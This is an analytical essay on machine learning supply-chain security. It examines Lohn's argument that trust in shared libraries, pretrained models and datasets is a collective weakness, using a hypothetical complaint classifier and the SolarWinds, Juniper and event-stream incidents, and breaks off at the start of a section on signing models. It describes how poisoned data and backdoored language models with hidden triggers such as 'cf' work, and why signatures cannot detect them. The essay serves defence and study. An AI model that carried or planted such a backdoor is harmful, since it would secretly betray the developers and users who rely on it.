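# Why the machine learning supply chain depends on trust: shared tools, pretrained models and public datasets as a common resource

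## The argument, and the three kinds of resource it concerns

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers usually assemble these systems from code, trained models and datasets that other people have published, generally free of charge, and add a comparatively small part of their own. The machine learning supply chain is everything that goes into a system before its developer adds anything, plus the people who make these ingredients and the sites that deliver them.

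Sharing resources saves developers a great deal of work, but it also lets strangers affect the result. In *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn (2021) argued that sharing explains much of the field's speed, and that the trust it requires is a security weakness for everyone who takes part. He sorted the shared resources into software libraries, pretrained models and datasets. A small example shows what each does and how little of a finished system its developer may have written.

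### A complaint classifier and its ingredients

A small firm that sells kitchen appliances online might receive several hundred messages a day and want a program to pick out the complaints, so that somebody can answer those first. Such a program is a classifier. It assigns each input (here a message) to one of a fixed set of classes (here "complaint" or "other").

The firm's only programmer starts by installing a library, which is published code that other programs can call so that their programmers don't have to write it themselves. She chooses PyTorch, which originated at Facebook. It supplies routines for preparing data, laying out a neural network (a model that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic) and adjusting that network during training. She calls these routines by name and never reads the code behind them.

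She then downloads a pretrained model, one that somebody else has already trained, from Hugging Face, the largest site that hosts and distributes models. It is a language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of ordinary writing from a very large body of text. The download is mostly a file of perhaps a hundred million numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. She can't read them the way she could read a line of code.

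The model has learned a good deal of English but nothing about sorting complaints, so the programmer needs labeled examples. She uses a public dataset of product reviews, each with the star rating its writer gave. She labels reviews with one or two stars "complaint" and those with four or five stars "other", and drops those with three. Lohn mentions one such collection, Amazon Reviews, among the free datasets that developers use.

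Now she can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The library feeds the model a handful of reviews at a time. For each review, the model produces a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the review is a complaint. The library measures how far the scores are from the right answers, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights at once. After thousands of rounds, the scores are mostly right. The programmer then tests the classifier on 300 old messages that a colleague has sorted by hand. Its labels match the colleague's on about nine in ten, and the firm starts using it.

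| Part of the classifier | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A script of about 60 lines that calls the library | The firm |
| The rule that turns stars into classes | The firm |
| 300 hand-sorted messages for the final test | The firm |
| PyTorch, and the further libraries that PyTorch calls | Many contributors whom the firm has never met |
| The language model's weights | Another company or a research group, using text the firm has never seen |
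| The reviews and their star ratings | Shoppers, and whoever collected their reviews |
| Storage and delivery of the library, the model and the reviews | The sites that host them |

Everything in the last four rows is upstream of the firm, because the firm builds its classifier from these things. If the firm published the finished classifier and a second company built on it, that company would be downstream of the firm.

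Lohn's own example is a similar hypothetical language system. It uses Hugging Face's library, which had almost a thousand contributors and depended on Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. Microsoft's GitHub hosted much of the code, Amazon distributed the pretrained models, and CrowdTangle, a Facebook service, supplied data. Lohn considered these organisations generally trustworthy, but he was less sure of all the individuals who work in them or contribute from outside. He thought it virtually impossible for a developer to find out who had shaped every component.

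### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means altering training data so that models trained on it learn something the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger.

One experiment that Lohn describes closely resembles the case of the complaint classifier. Researchers prepared a pretrained language model so that unusual letter combinations such as "cf" and "bb" would control whether a review classifier built on it returned "positive" or "negative". The model behaved normally on all other text, and the backdoor could survive retraining on new data. If the kitchen firm had downloaded such a model, its final test results would have been just as good, because none of the 300 messages would have contained these combinations. Anyone who knew them could have used them to control whether a message was classified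 as a complaint.

Lohn uses the word "poison" more loosely than this. He applies it to a flaw that researchers reported in 2019 in NumPy, a numerical library that most machine-learning libraries rely on. The flaw let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine and had a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10, but Lohn gives no sign that anybody planted it. It made NumPy vulnerable to attackers, whereas a malicious resource is one that somebody made or altered to do harm. Evidence that vulnerable resources are common does not show that malicious ones are. Official terms have since become more precise. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) separately and gives supply chain attacks their own category.

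### Five premises and a conclusion

Lohn wrote for policymakers and did not number his steps. In order, they run as follows.

1. Progress in machine learning rests on sharing.
2. Users rely on what others share without checking it.
3. An attacker can corrupt each of the three resources: libraries, pretrained models and datasets.
4. Corruption in a shared resource reaches everyone who builds on it.
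5. Corruption is hard to detect.

The conclusion is that trust in shared resources is a collective security weakness. It is collective because the same file is in thousands of systems, and no user can remove the exposure just by being careful with the part they wrote.

### The precedents from ordinary software

In 2021 Lohn could point to many laboratory demonstrations of attacks on machine-learning systems, but he cited no case of a criminal or a government poisoning a public dataset or a pretrained model. His evidence that attackers target upstream sources came from conventional software.

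His most prominent case was SolarWinds, a company whose Orion program helps organisations manage their networks. Intruders slipped malicious code into Orion's updates, and customers installed them as they would any other update. The campaign came to light in December 2020. The *Joint Statement* (2021) from the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA, the four US agencies that handled the response, put the number of affected customers at about 18,000 and called the attacker "likely Russian in origin". The intruders had gone on to break into the systems of a much smaller number of customers. Investigators had by then identified fewer than ten US government agencies among them.

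The break-in at Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, lasted longer. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed it in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* from dozens of versions of the software that runs Juniper's NetScreen devices. By the autumn of 2012 somebody had replaced a constant in the source code that generates random numbers for encryption. Anyone who knew the secret number behind the new constant could decrypt customers' private traffic. By April 2013 another change had added a fixed password that gave full control of a device. Official releases contained the new constant until December 2015, when Juniper announced that it had found both changes while reviewing its code.

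The intruder at Juniper had to change very little because the product was already vulnerable. A second random number generator should have masked the output of the weak one, but it never ran because of a programming error made in 2008. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers had made that error. An accredited laboratory certified the product without noticing the error.

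SolarWinds and Juniper sold closed products, so their cases show how far corruption can spread from an upstream source but are no particular evidence against open sharing. Event-stream is closer to the kitchen firm's situation. It was a free JavaScript library, downloaded about two million times a week by Lohn's account, and its volunteer author had tired of maintaining it. In 2018 he handed it to another volunteer who had offered to help. Lohn writes that the newcomer immediately altered the code to steal Bitcoin. Grander and Tal's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* gives a slower timeline. The new maintainer made harmless edits for a few days, then on 9 September made event-stream depend on flatmap-stream, a small outside package that was also harmless at the time. On 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream appeared with malicious code, and from then on anyone who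 installed the affected release of event-stream received that code too, though a line-by-line review of event-stream's own code would have found nothing wrong.

The package stayed up until 26 November. Grander and Tal report that by then it had been downloaded some 8 million times, and that 3,931 other packages depended on event-stream. It was discovered by accident, when the malicious code's outdated encryption routine triggered a warning in a different program and a developer asked why. Hardly any of the downloads led to harm. According to *Details about the event-stream incident* by npm, the company that distributed the library, the code did nothing unless it was running in the build process of one application, a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. Inside the wallet, it targeted accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

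### What would count against each premise

The claim that progress depends on sharing is empirical, but nobody can observe a world in which researchers kept their code and data to themselves. Lohn (2022), in *Securing the Digital Commons*, his testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives, supports the claim with examples of labour saved. In 2016 Google's engineers cut the code of the company's translation service from 500,000 lines to 500, which relied on 2.5 million lines of TensorFlow. (TensorFlow is Google's own library, so the example is better evidence for the value of reuse than for reliance on strangers.) Lohn also cites ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that took two and a half years and $500,000 to build, and which its maker then released to everyone. A group of developers who did without outside resources and advanced about as fast, for about the same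 money, would be evidence against the claim. The security argument does not depend on it, since that argument needs only the more modest fact that systems now in use contain shared parts. But the claim does affect how much a remedy would sacrifice, because people could simply stop sharing if it contributed little.

Whether users rely on shared resources without checking them depends partly on what counts as a check. The kitchen firm measured how often the classifier was right, but it did not establish that the model file was the one its maker had published, or that the maker was honest. Lohn's evidence mostly concerns whether a file is the one its maker published. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and comparing hashes can reveal that the file has changed on its way to the user. Lohn found that machine-learning libraries generally skipped this comparison, and that those that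 made it often used MD5, a method that had been broken for 15 years. Once "check" is defined, a survey or a set of download records could refute the premise by showing that most developers do verify where their components come from and what is in them.

The premise that an attacker can corrupt each resource is the easiest of the five to establish, because one working demonstration per resource is enough. For datasets, Lohn cites researchers who caused a model to mistake aeroplanes for frogs through tiny changes to pictures of frogs, with every label left correct. For pretrained models, the demonstration is the review classifier with its "cf" and "bb". For libraries, he shows a picture of the Georgetown campus that turns into a triceratops when a flawed routine shrinks it to 299 by 299 pixels, the size one well-known image classifier requires. To overturn the premise, a critic would have to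 show that such demonstrations fail outside the laboratory or assume access that real attackers cannot get. The premise is only that corruption is possible, so it leaves open what an attack would cost and how many people could carry one out.

The claim that corruption reaches everyone downstream conflates delivery with harm. Delivery is nearly true by definition, since anyone who builds on the altered version of a file has that version in their system. Whether it harms them is an empirical question, and Lohn writes only that systems depending on a contaminated model "may also be contaminated". In both SolarWinds and event-stream, far more users received the corrupted code than were harmed by it. This is little comfort, because the event-stream users who lost nothing were spared only by the attacker's choice of target, and a different payload would have reached them by the same route. Pretrained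 models raise a further question that these precedents do not, because users usually train a model further before they deploy it. Lohn told Congress that backdoors can survive this adaptation to a new task. If experiments showed that ordinary fine-tuning reliably removes them, the premise would fail for most uses of pretrained models, though it would still hold for libraries.

How hard tampering is to detect depends on who is looking. A national laboratory can find things that a firm with one programmer may miss. By Lohn's own account, it also depends on the resource. Crude relabelling of a dataset, such as tagging a fighter jet as a passenger jet, may be too easy to detect to be worth an attacker's effort, and defenders can thwart the image-shrinking attack once they know to look for it. His strongest statement is about pretrained models. He told Congress in 2022 that there was "no good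 way to know" whether a downloaded model has a backdoor. The Juniper case helps explain why models should be the hardest of the three to check. Checkoway and colleagues found that the sabotaged generator's output was indistinguishable from that of earlier versions, so no test of the output could have exposed the change. People found it by reading the code, which they can't do with a file of weights. The premise that tampering is hard to detect would no longer hold if somebody produced a test that ordinary users could afford and that caught backdoors even when the attacker knew how it worked.

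This last premise also makes the evidence for the rest of the argument harder to interpret. If corruption is hard to detect, a short list of known incidents is equally consistent with few attacks and with many that nobody has noticed. The event-stream attack might have gone unnoticed if not for a stray warning message. But if the argument treated a lack of known incidents as support, no evidence could count against it, so the case has to rest on experiments and on attacks that people have found.

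The five premises establish that there is an opening for attack, but an opening does damage only if somebody with the means wants to use it. To argue that somebody will, Lohn cites the record of Russian and Chinese government hackers against ordinary software, and infers that machine-learning systems will attract them as those systems grow more valuable. The inference is reasonable, but it extrapolates from one kind of target to another, and Lohn's confidence varies. At one point he writes that poison in the well "seems inevitable", but in his conclusion he concedes that it is "difficult to know exactly how serious the security risks are" and says only that they are likely to be significant. The more cautious statement fits his evidence better. It also fits his advice to the US government, half of which concerns ways to find out how large the risk is.

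## How far progress in machine learning rests on sharing

The premise that progress rests on sharing conflates three claims: that sharing is common, that it saves developers time and money, and that the field would have advanced much more slowly without it. Lohn makes the third claim, which is the strongest.

Download records and inventories of finished software can show that sharing is common. Savings are harder to establish, because they depend on what the users of a free component would have done without it. They might have written their own, bought one or dropped the project, each at a different cost. The nearest thing to a comparison group for testing whether progress depends on sharing is the companies that keep the weights of their best models private.

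### Code

Google Translate's code shrank from 500,000 lines to 500, but only partly because of shared code. Google's engineers began to use the TensorFlow library, which replaced some of the lines. They also replaced the older translation method with a neural network, which made other lines unnecessary because it learns from examples much of what programmers used to write by hand. The totals don't show how many lines each change removed.

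Lohn also looked up how often people downloaded the main libraries from PyPI, the site that distributes most Python code. His monthly figures, collected on 7 March 2021, were about 4 million for TensorFlow, 1.6 million for scikit-learn (a library for simpler statistical models) and 1.4 million for Keras, which makes neural networks easier to build. His figure for PyTorch, 15,798, can't be right, because PyTorch was already TensorFlow's main rival. PyPI distributes PyTorch under the name "torch", so he probably counted a placeholder package called "pytorch".

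Download counts don't translate into numbers of users. A company's test servers may download the same library hundreds of times a day, while one download may serve a whole laboratory. Checking what finished programs contain avoids this problem. According to The Decoder's *Study*, a news report on research from Harvard Business School, 96% of codebases contain open-source software, and it makes up as much as 99.9% of the code in some commercial products.

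In a Harvard working paper published in January 2024, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated how much more companies would spend on software if open-source software did not exist. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the research. Whitacre (2024) explains and criticizes their calculation in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*. They estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. They then assumed that every company using a package would have to write its own version, which raised the total to $8.8 trillion, equivalent to writing the average package about 2,100 times. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding the two figures gives $12.2 trillion, so they concluded that companies would spend 3.5 times as much without open-source software.

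Whitacre objects that no company would face such a bill, because if a free package disappeared, some firm would write a replacement and sell it to the others. An appendix to the working paper gives an estimate of $177 million for this case, roughly 50,000 times less. At that figure, total spending on software would hardly change.

Whitacre is right that thousands of companies would not each write the same code, but $177 million looks too low because it is a small fraction of the cost of writing the code even once. The sellers would never recover that cost unless the figure covers only a short period. The true saving is probably above $4.15 billion and far below $8.8 trillion. One reason to put it above the lower figure is that somebody has to maintain the code. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024), which compares ways of valuing open-source projects, notes that estimates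 based on lines of code ignore maintenance and non-technical work.

All these estimates are for software in general. For machine learning, the method would also miss one of the most expensive components, because counting lines of code assigns almost no value to a file of model weights.

### Models

Since June 2020, Hugging Face has logged downloads of the models it hosts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses the log up to August 2025. Four of the paper's nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team could use internal records, whereas the public can see only the last 30 days of downloads for each model.

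They counted at most one download per user per day, so that a program fetching a model every hour would not inflate the total. They also dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. They report analysing 2.2 billion downloads, but elsewhere the paper gives a smaller total for the whole site, 1.7 billion "unique, cumulative" downloads. The two numbers must follow different counting rules, though the paper does not explain the difference. Either number is large enough to show that sharing models is common.

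To measure popularity, the team also excluded downloads of any model more than a year old. Old models would otherwise dominate, because outdated software keeps downloading them automatically. Even current software such as vLLM, which developers use to run language models, downloads a small, old model called OPT-125M during its automatic tests, although hardly anybody uses that model for anything else. The filter makes sense in a study of popularity, but it removes downloads that matter for supply chain security, because a corrupted file can reach a test server even if nobody ever uses the model.

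After excluding automatic downloads, Longpre and colleagues tracked how developers' shares of downloads changed. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads, and the hundred largest developers for over 90%. Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable model that generates pictures from written descriptions, was then released, and volunteers published thousands of variants of it, many for particular artistic styles. Models of this type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year. The share of developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half, even though the team credited each adapted model to whoever had made the original. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together drew 14% of the latest year's downloads.

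Stable Diffusion provides about the best evidence in these records that sharing speeds up progress. Within months of its release, people who could never have trained the model were building on it. But the log records only downloads, so it doesn't measure the quality of the results, and it omits anyone who was developing an image generator privately at the time.

For more detail, the team took the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the sample contained only 2,875 different models, but these accounted for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators read each model's documentation and recorded who had published it, how its developer had trained or adapted it, and whether the training data was public.

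| Share of downloads in the sample | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Published by individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Quantised | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Training data named and publicly available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

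Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory. A new group of intermediaries does much of this work, repackaging models that others have trained for ordinary computers or particular programs. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of the latest year's downloads. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. A developer who downloads a repackaged DeepSeek model relies on both DeepSeek and whoever converted the file. Models that had been adapted two or more times made up 7% of downloads.

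Longpre and colleagues report that models with named and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of the drop comes from their rules for adapted models, where annotators looked only at data used in the adaptation. If someone adapted BERT, an early Google language model with public training data, and mentioned no additional data, annotators recorded the result as "not disclosed". Quantising requires no new training data, so the rise of the intermediaries would have lowered the share even if the original developers had become no more secretive.

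Developers of open models now disclose little about their training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, looked at 16 notable open releases for a report in September 2026. None came with the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. Other developers can still download and adapt such a model, but they can't rebuild it or inspect its training data.

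How much a free model saves its user in training costs depends on its size. In 2025 the average downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million, a few times as many as the language model in the kitchen firm's classifier. So the typical download presumably saves its user a modest amount, while a small number save a very large amount.

Frank Nagle, who co-wrote the Harvard estimate, and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology have also estimated how much customers could save by choosing open models over closed ones. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes their study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers pay to run models from many companies. Between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word) and open ones 23 cents. Nagle and Yue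 calculated that customers would have spent over 70% less if they had switched wherever an open model performed better than the closed one they were using. Across a world market of about $35 billion a year, that would save about $25 billion.

The saving is hypothetical and leaves out the cost of switching. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running models, and Longpre and colleagues rejected its figures as a measure of use because its customers and its selection of models were too limited. Those customers had also mostly declined the saving. Closed models processed nearly 80% of the tokens and brought in nearly 96% of the revenue, even though Nagle expects the site to attract people willing to use open models. He thinks some customers underrate what open models can do, but they may also have needed something that benchmarks don't measure. Their habits have since changed.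 Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights.

### Datasets

For datasets, Lohn's main example is ImageNet, which by 2021 had grown to more than 14 million labelled pictures in over 20,000 categories. He writes that thousands of researchers use the most common datasets over and over. Recent surveys of smaller fields confirm that researchers reuse the same datasets, though not always on the scale of ImageNet.

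*Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) surveys 204 papers that use records of students' work to understand and improve teaching. The papers used 172 datasets, of which 116 (67.4%) came from earlier publications. Four of the 20 most popular datasets came from a single online tutoring system. The field is small, though, so even a popular dataset may have few users, and two prize-winning datasets were each used in only six papers. In neuromorphic computing, which models its hardware and software on nerve cells, *LAND* (2026) found about 14 citations of datasets for every new dataset. The median paper cited only one dataset, so it had no second dataset that might reveal a flaw in the first.

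*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) draws on a collection of 270 datasets used in research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. It finds that researchers use a small number of these datasets repeatedly and many others only occasionally. This is partly because of what the research needs, but also because of how the makers distribute, document and maintain each dataset. Some datasets therefore become standard partly because they are convenient.

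Sharing data saves labour and also lets researchers compare methods. If two groups test their methods on different pictures, nobody can tell which method is better, so even a laboratory that could afford its own collection has reason to use the same one as everyone else. Estimates of replacement cost leave out this benefit to progress. A company could pay for a private version of ImageNet, but that dataset would become a common benchmark only if competitors used it too.

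Language models need far more text than any hand-labelled collection contains. Many developers take it from the web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit maintains. People wrote most of this shared text without intending it as training data.

### The closed leaders

The most capable models, however, are closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to theirs but don't release the weights. If sharing drives progress, it is odd that these companies are ahead of developers who release their best models.

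Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the development of AI, has measured how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best models overall. It combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which no model had been clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

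The result depends on what "clearly" means. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamplings of the benchmark results. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, they counted it as having caught up. When they instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, less than the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. But Kimi's plausible range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so the two might well count as level under the 5% test.

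Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the comparison may leave out the strongest closed systems. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, has since rebuilt its index so that developers can't train on most of it.

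Other estimates are similar, though they vary with the task. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months, Tom's Hardware reports, by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, measured in human working time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for cybersecurity, of six to seven months. The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, on 3 December 2026 put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

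Most developers lack the hardware to make full use of the best open models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. Tom's Hardware reports that, on the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single processor was 23 points below. For a firm with one programmer and one machine, the practical lag is therefore well over four months.

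These results are evidence against the idea that shared models lead progress, since closed models reach each level of performance first. They are much weaker evidence about whether closed developers could have reached those levels without other people's code and data. People who argue that progress depends on sharing usually reply that they could not have.

Nearly all codebases contain open-source software, so AI companies probably rely on it too. Some of these companies also share their own work while keeping part of it closed. Google published TensorFlow and Facebook published PyTorch, and both companies benefit when outsiders improve these tools. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models alongside the closed ones they sell. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP, which matches pictures with text, was among the most downloaded models of all time.

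Closed developers publish little about their training data, but most of it must come from outside the company or from other models, because there is too much for a company's staff to have written. Eastwood mentions datasets of a trillion tokens as part of the work behind a leading model. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day on 250 days a year would need about four million years to produce that much text. Not all of it may be a free shared resource, since a company can also buy text from publishers or collect it from its customers. Only the developers know how much comes from the open web.

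Without shared components, a large company might only be delayed, while a small one might never build its own system. Google and Facebook could each afford to write their own library, and a company of that size could probably replace many other shared components given time. The kitchen firm could not, and without a free library and language model, its programmer is unlikely to have spent years writing substitutes. The firm would have paid another company for a finished classifier or kept sorting its messages by hand.

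## What users trust, and what a signature can prove

Lohn's second premise is that most users rely on shared resources without checking them, as the kitchen firm's programmer did with PyTorch and her language model.

Trusting a resource here means relying on it without having checked it, when its maker could betray that reliance. The programmer trusts the makers of her language model, because they could have given it a backdoor and she has done nothing that would reveal one. She would have justified confidence instead if she had good evidence that the model was sound, for example if independent laboratories had repeated the training, got the same weights and examined the data. Other users have no choice, such as a firm that thinks poorly of a free model's makers but can't afford to train its own.

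Download counts don't show which of these users have checked a model, or which would drop it if they could afford something else. These differences affect which remedies would help. A firm with no alternative gains nothing from a warning to be less trusting, but it would benefit from a cheap and reliable way to check the model.

### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how reading the source code, the obvious way to check ordinary software, can fail. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave it as his Turing Award lecture. It concerns the compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version has to be compiled by an older one.

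His argument has three steps. The first is that someone can write a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source code. The program can also include any amount of extra material, which it will copy too.

Thompson then showed that a compiler can contain something that is no longer in its source code. In his harmless example, programmers want to write "\v" for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise "\v", so somebody writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The new compiler recognises "\v", so its source code can now define "\v" simply as "\v", because the compiler that translates this line already contains the number. The 11 is no longer in the source code, but every later compiler gets it from the one before.

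The last step uses both tricks for an attack. Thompson altered the compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and mistranslate it, so that the resulting program accepted each user's real password and also one that Thompson knew. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would have seen this alteration, so he added a second, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations again. He could then compile the altered source code once, install the result as the official compiler and delete the alterations from the source code. The source code of both programs was then clean, but every compiler built from it still contained both alterations.

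Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* adds that Thompson tried the attack on real users, who noticed nothing even when they examined the machine code, because the compiler had also corrupted the tool that displayed it. The lecture doesn't mention this, though Thompson refers to the bug he "planted".

Thompson showed that reading source code is informative only if the machine code really came from that source, and that the tools that translate the source can produce machine code that doesn't match it. His moral, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," is useless as advice, because nobody writes every program they run, and he pointed out that the same attack could start in the hardware.

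Models are harder to verify than compiled programs. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training code. Even someone who had all of the data could not tell by reading it whether it had produced a particular file of weights.

### Compiling twice

Schneier writes that Thompson's attack had a reputation for being impossible to defend against. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) described a defence that requires the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from somewhere else.

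The tester first uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting new compiler should behave as the source code prescribes, though its machine code will normally differ from the suspect's because different compilers translate the same instructions in different ways. The tester then uses this new compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source code, the second output should match it bit for bit. If the suspect contains Thompson's alterations, the two files will differ, because the alterations were never in the source code and the second compiler would not have added them.

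The compiler has to produce the same output whenever it receives the same input, or the comparison is meaningless. The second compiler can contain hidden behaviour, as long as none of it would affect this test. The defender chooses the second compiler, possibly long after the attack, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might pick.

Wheeler's first version of the method applied only to compilers that compile themselves. He extended it to other compilers in a 2009 dissertation, which he summarises and defends in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust*. He proved the method correct under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted copy of the Lisp compiler, and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

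A match means only that the source code accurately describes the compiler, so somebody still has to read that code. Wheeler says the method would typically miss a case like Microsoft's Visual Studio, one version of which quietly added code for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled, as users discovered in 2016. But he considers the gain large, because programmers know how to review source code. He argues that the problem with compilers was that nobody could independently verify them, not that people had to trust them, since everybody has to rely on others for food and shelter.

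### Four questions about a download

Someone who downloads a library, model or dataset may want to know who published it, whether it is unchanged, how it was made and how it behaves. Most security tools address only one or two of these questions, but users can easily assume that they cover the rest.

Users can check whether a file is unchanged by comparing its hash with the one its maker announced. But Dhekne (2026) points out in *Modelstamp* that an attacker who can replace both the file and the announced hash can make the two match. The reference hash therefore has to be kept where the attacker can't change it. The check is quick. Dhekne's tool took about 3.3 seconds to verify a one-gigabyte file. At that rate, the kitchen firm's language model, with a hundred million four-byte weights, would take little more than a second.

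A signature also gives evidence about who published the file. The publisher keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a related number, the public key. Software combines the private key with the file to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that they were the key's rightful holder. Attackers have published releases with stolen credentials.

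Keys are also a nuisance to manage. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) lists eight ways signing can fail without any attack, including expired keys, revoked keys and public keys that users can't find. If the distributing site signs on the maker's behalf, the maker has less to do, but users can't detect a change that happened on the site before it signed.

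Sigstore, a free signing service, removes most of the key management. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. The publisher signs the file, and Sigstore enters the signature in a transparency log, a public record of who signed what. Users check the log instead of collecting publishers' keys. Publishers can also watch the log for signatures that somebody else made in their name. *Sentry* (2025) applies the same combination of identity, signature and log to models and datasets. The log doesn't show which site delivered a file, because a file that its publisher uploads to two sites has the same signature on both.

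Other documents describe how a resource was made. A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists its parts. CycloneDX, one of the standard formats, has a version for machine learning. An inventory of event-stream would have listed flatmap-stream but not shown that it was malicious. Inventories can also be wrong. Dhekne cites research showing that tools that infer the list from a Python project's files leave out components or give the wrong versions.

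A build record contains more than a list of parts. SLSA is a framework for such records, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists their contents: who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and a hash of each component.

| | Who published it? | Is it unchanged? | How did its maker produce it? | How does it behave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No | Yes, if the reference hash is genuine | No | No |
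| Signature | Yes, if only the publisher has the key | Yes | No | No |
| Transparency log | Adds a public record of who signed | Only together with the signature | No | No |
| Component inventory | No | No | Lists the parts | No |
| Build record | Names the builder | Only with a signature | Lists parts, steps and settings | No |

The last column is the one that matters for a backdoor. Users can learn how a resource behaves only by reading it, testing it or trusting someone else's account of it.

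### A signed model with poisoned training data

Suppose a university laboratory trains a classifier on a public collection of reviews. Unknown to the laboratory, an outsider has altered some of the reviews so that any model trained on them learns a trigger. The laboratory publishes the classifier with a hash, signs it through Sigstore and adds an inventory that names the collection.

The classifier that the kitchen firm downloads had a backdoor in its weights before the laboratory signed it, and it passes every check the firm can make. The hash matches because nobody has changed the file since then, the signature is valid because the laboratory did publish it, and the inventory is accurate. The tools all worked correctly, but none of them tests how the model behaves. Dhekne acknowledges the same limit for *Modelstamp*, where a model that was malicious when first recorded will pass every later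 check.

The paperwork would become useful once somebody discovered the poisoned reviews. The firm could then learn from the inventory that its classifier was affected, and use the hash to identify the exact file to withdraw. A firm that hadn't documented its classifier might never learn that it was affected.

Even this benefit depends on trusting what the laboratory says about its training data. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), no efficient cryptographic method yet exists to tie a statement about training data to the resulting model. Researchers are working on proofs of how a developer trained a model. Such a proof would correctly confirm that the laboratory trained on the reviews it named, but the model would still contain the backdoor.

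### The proposal to sign models

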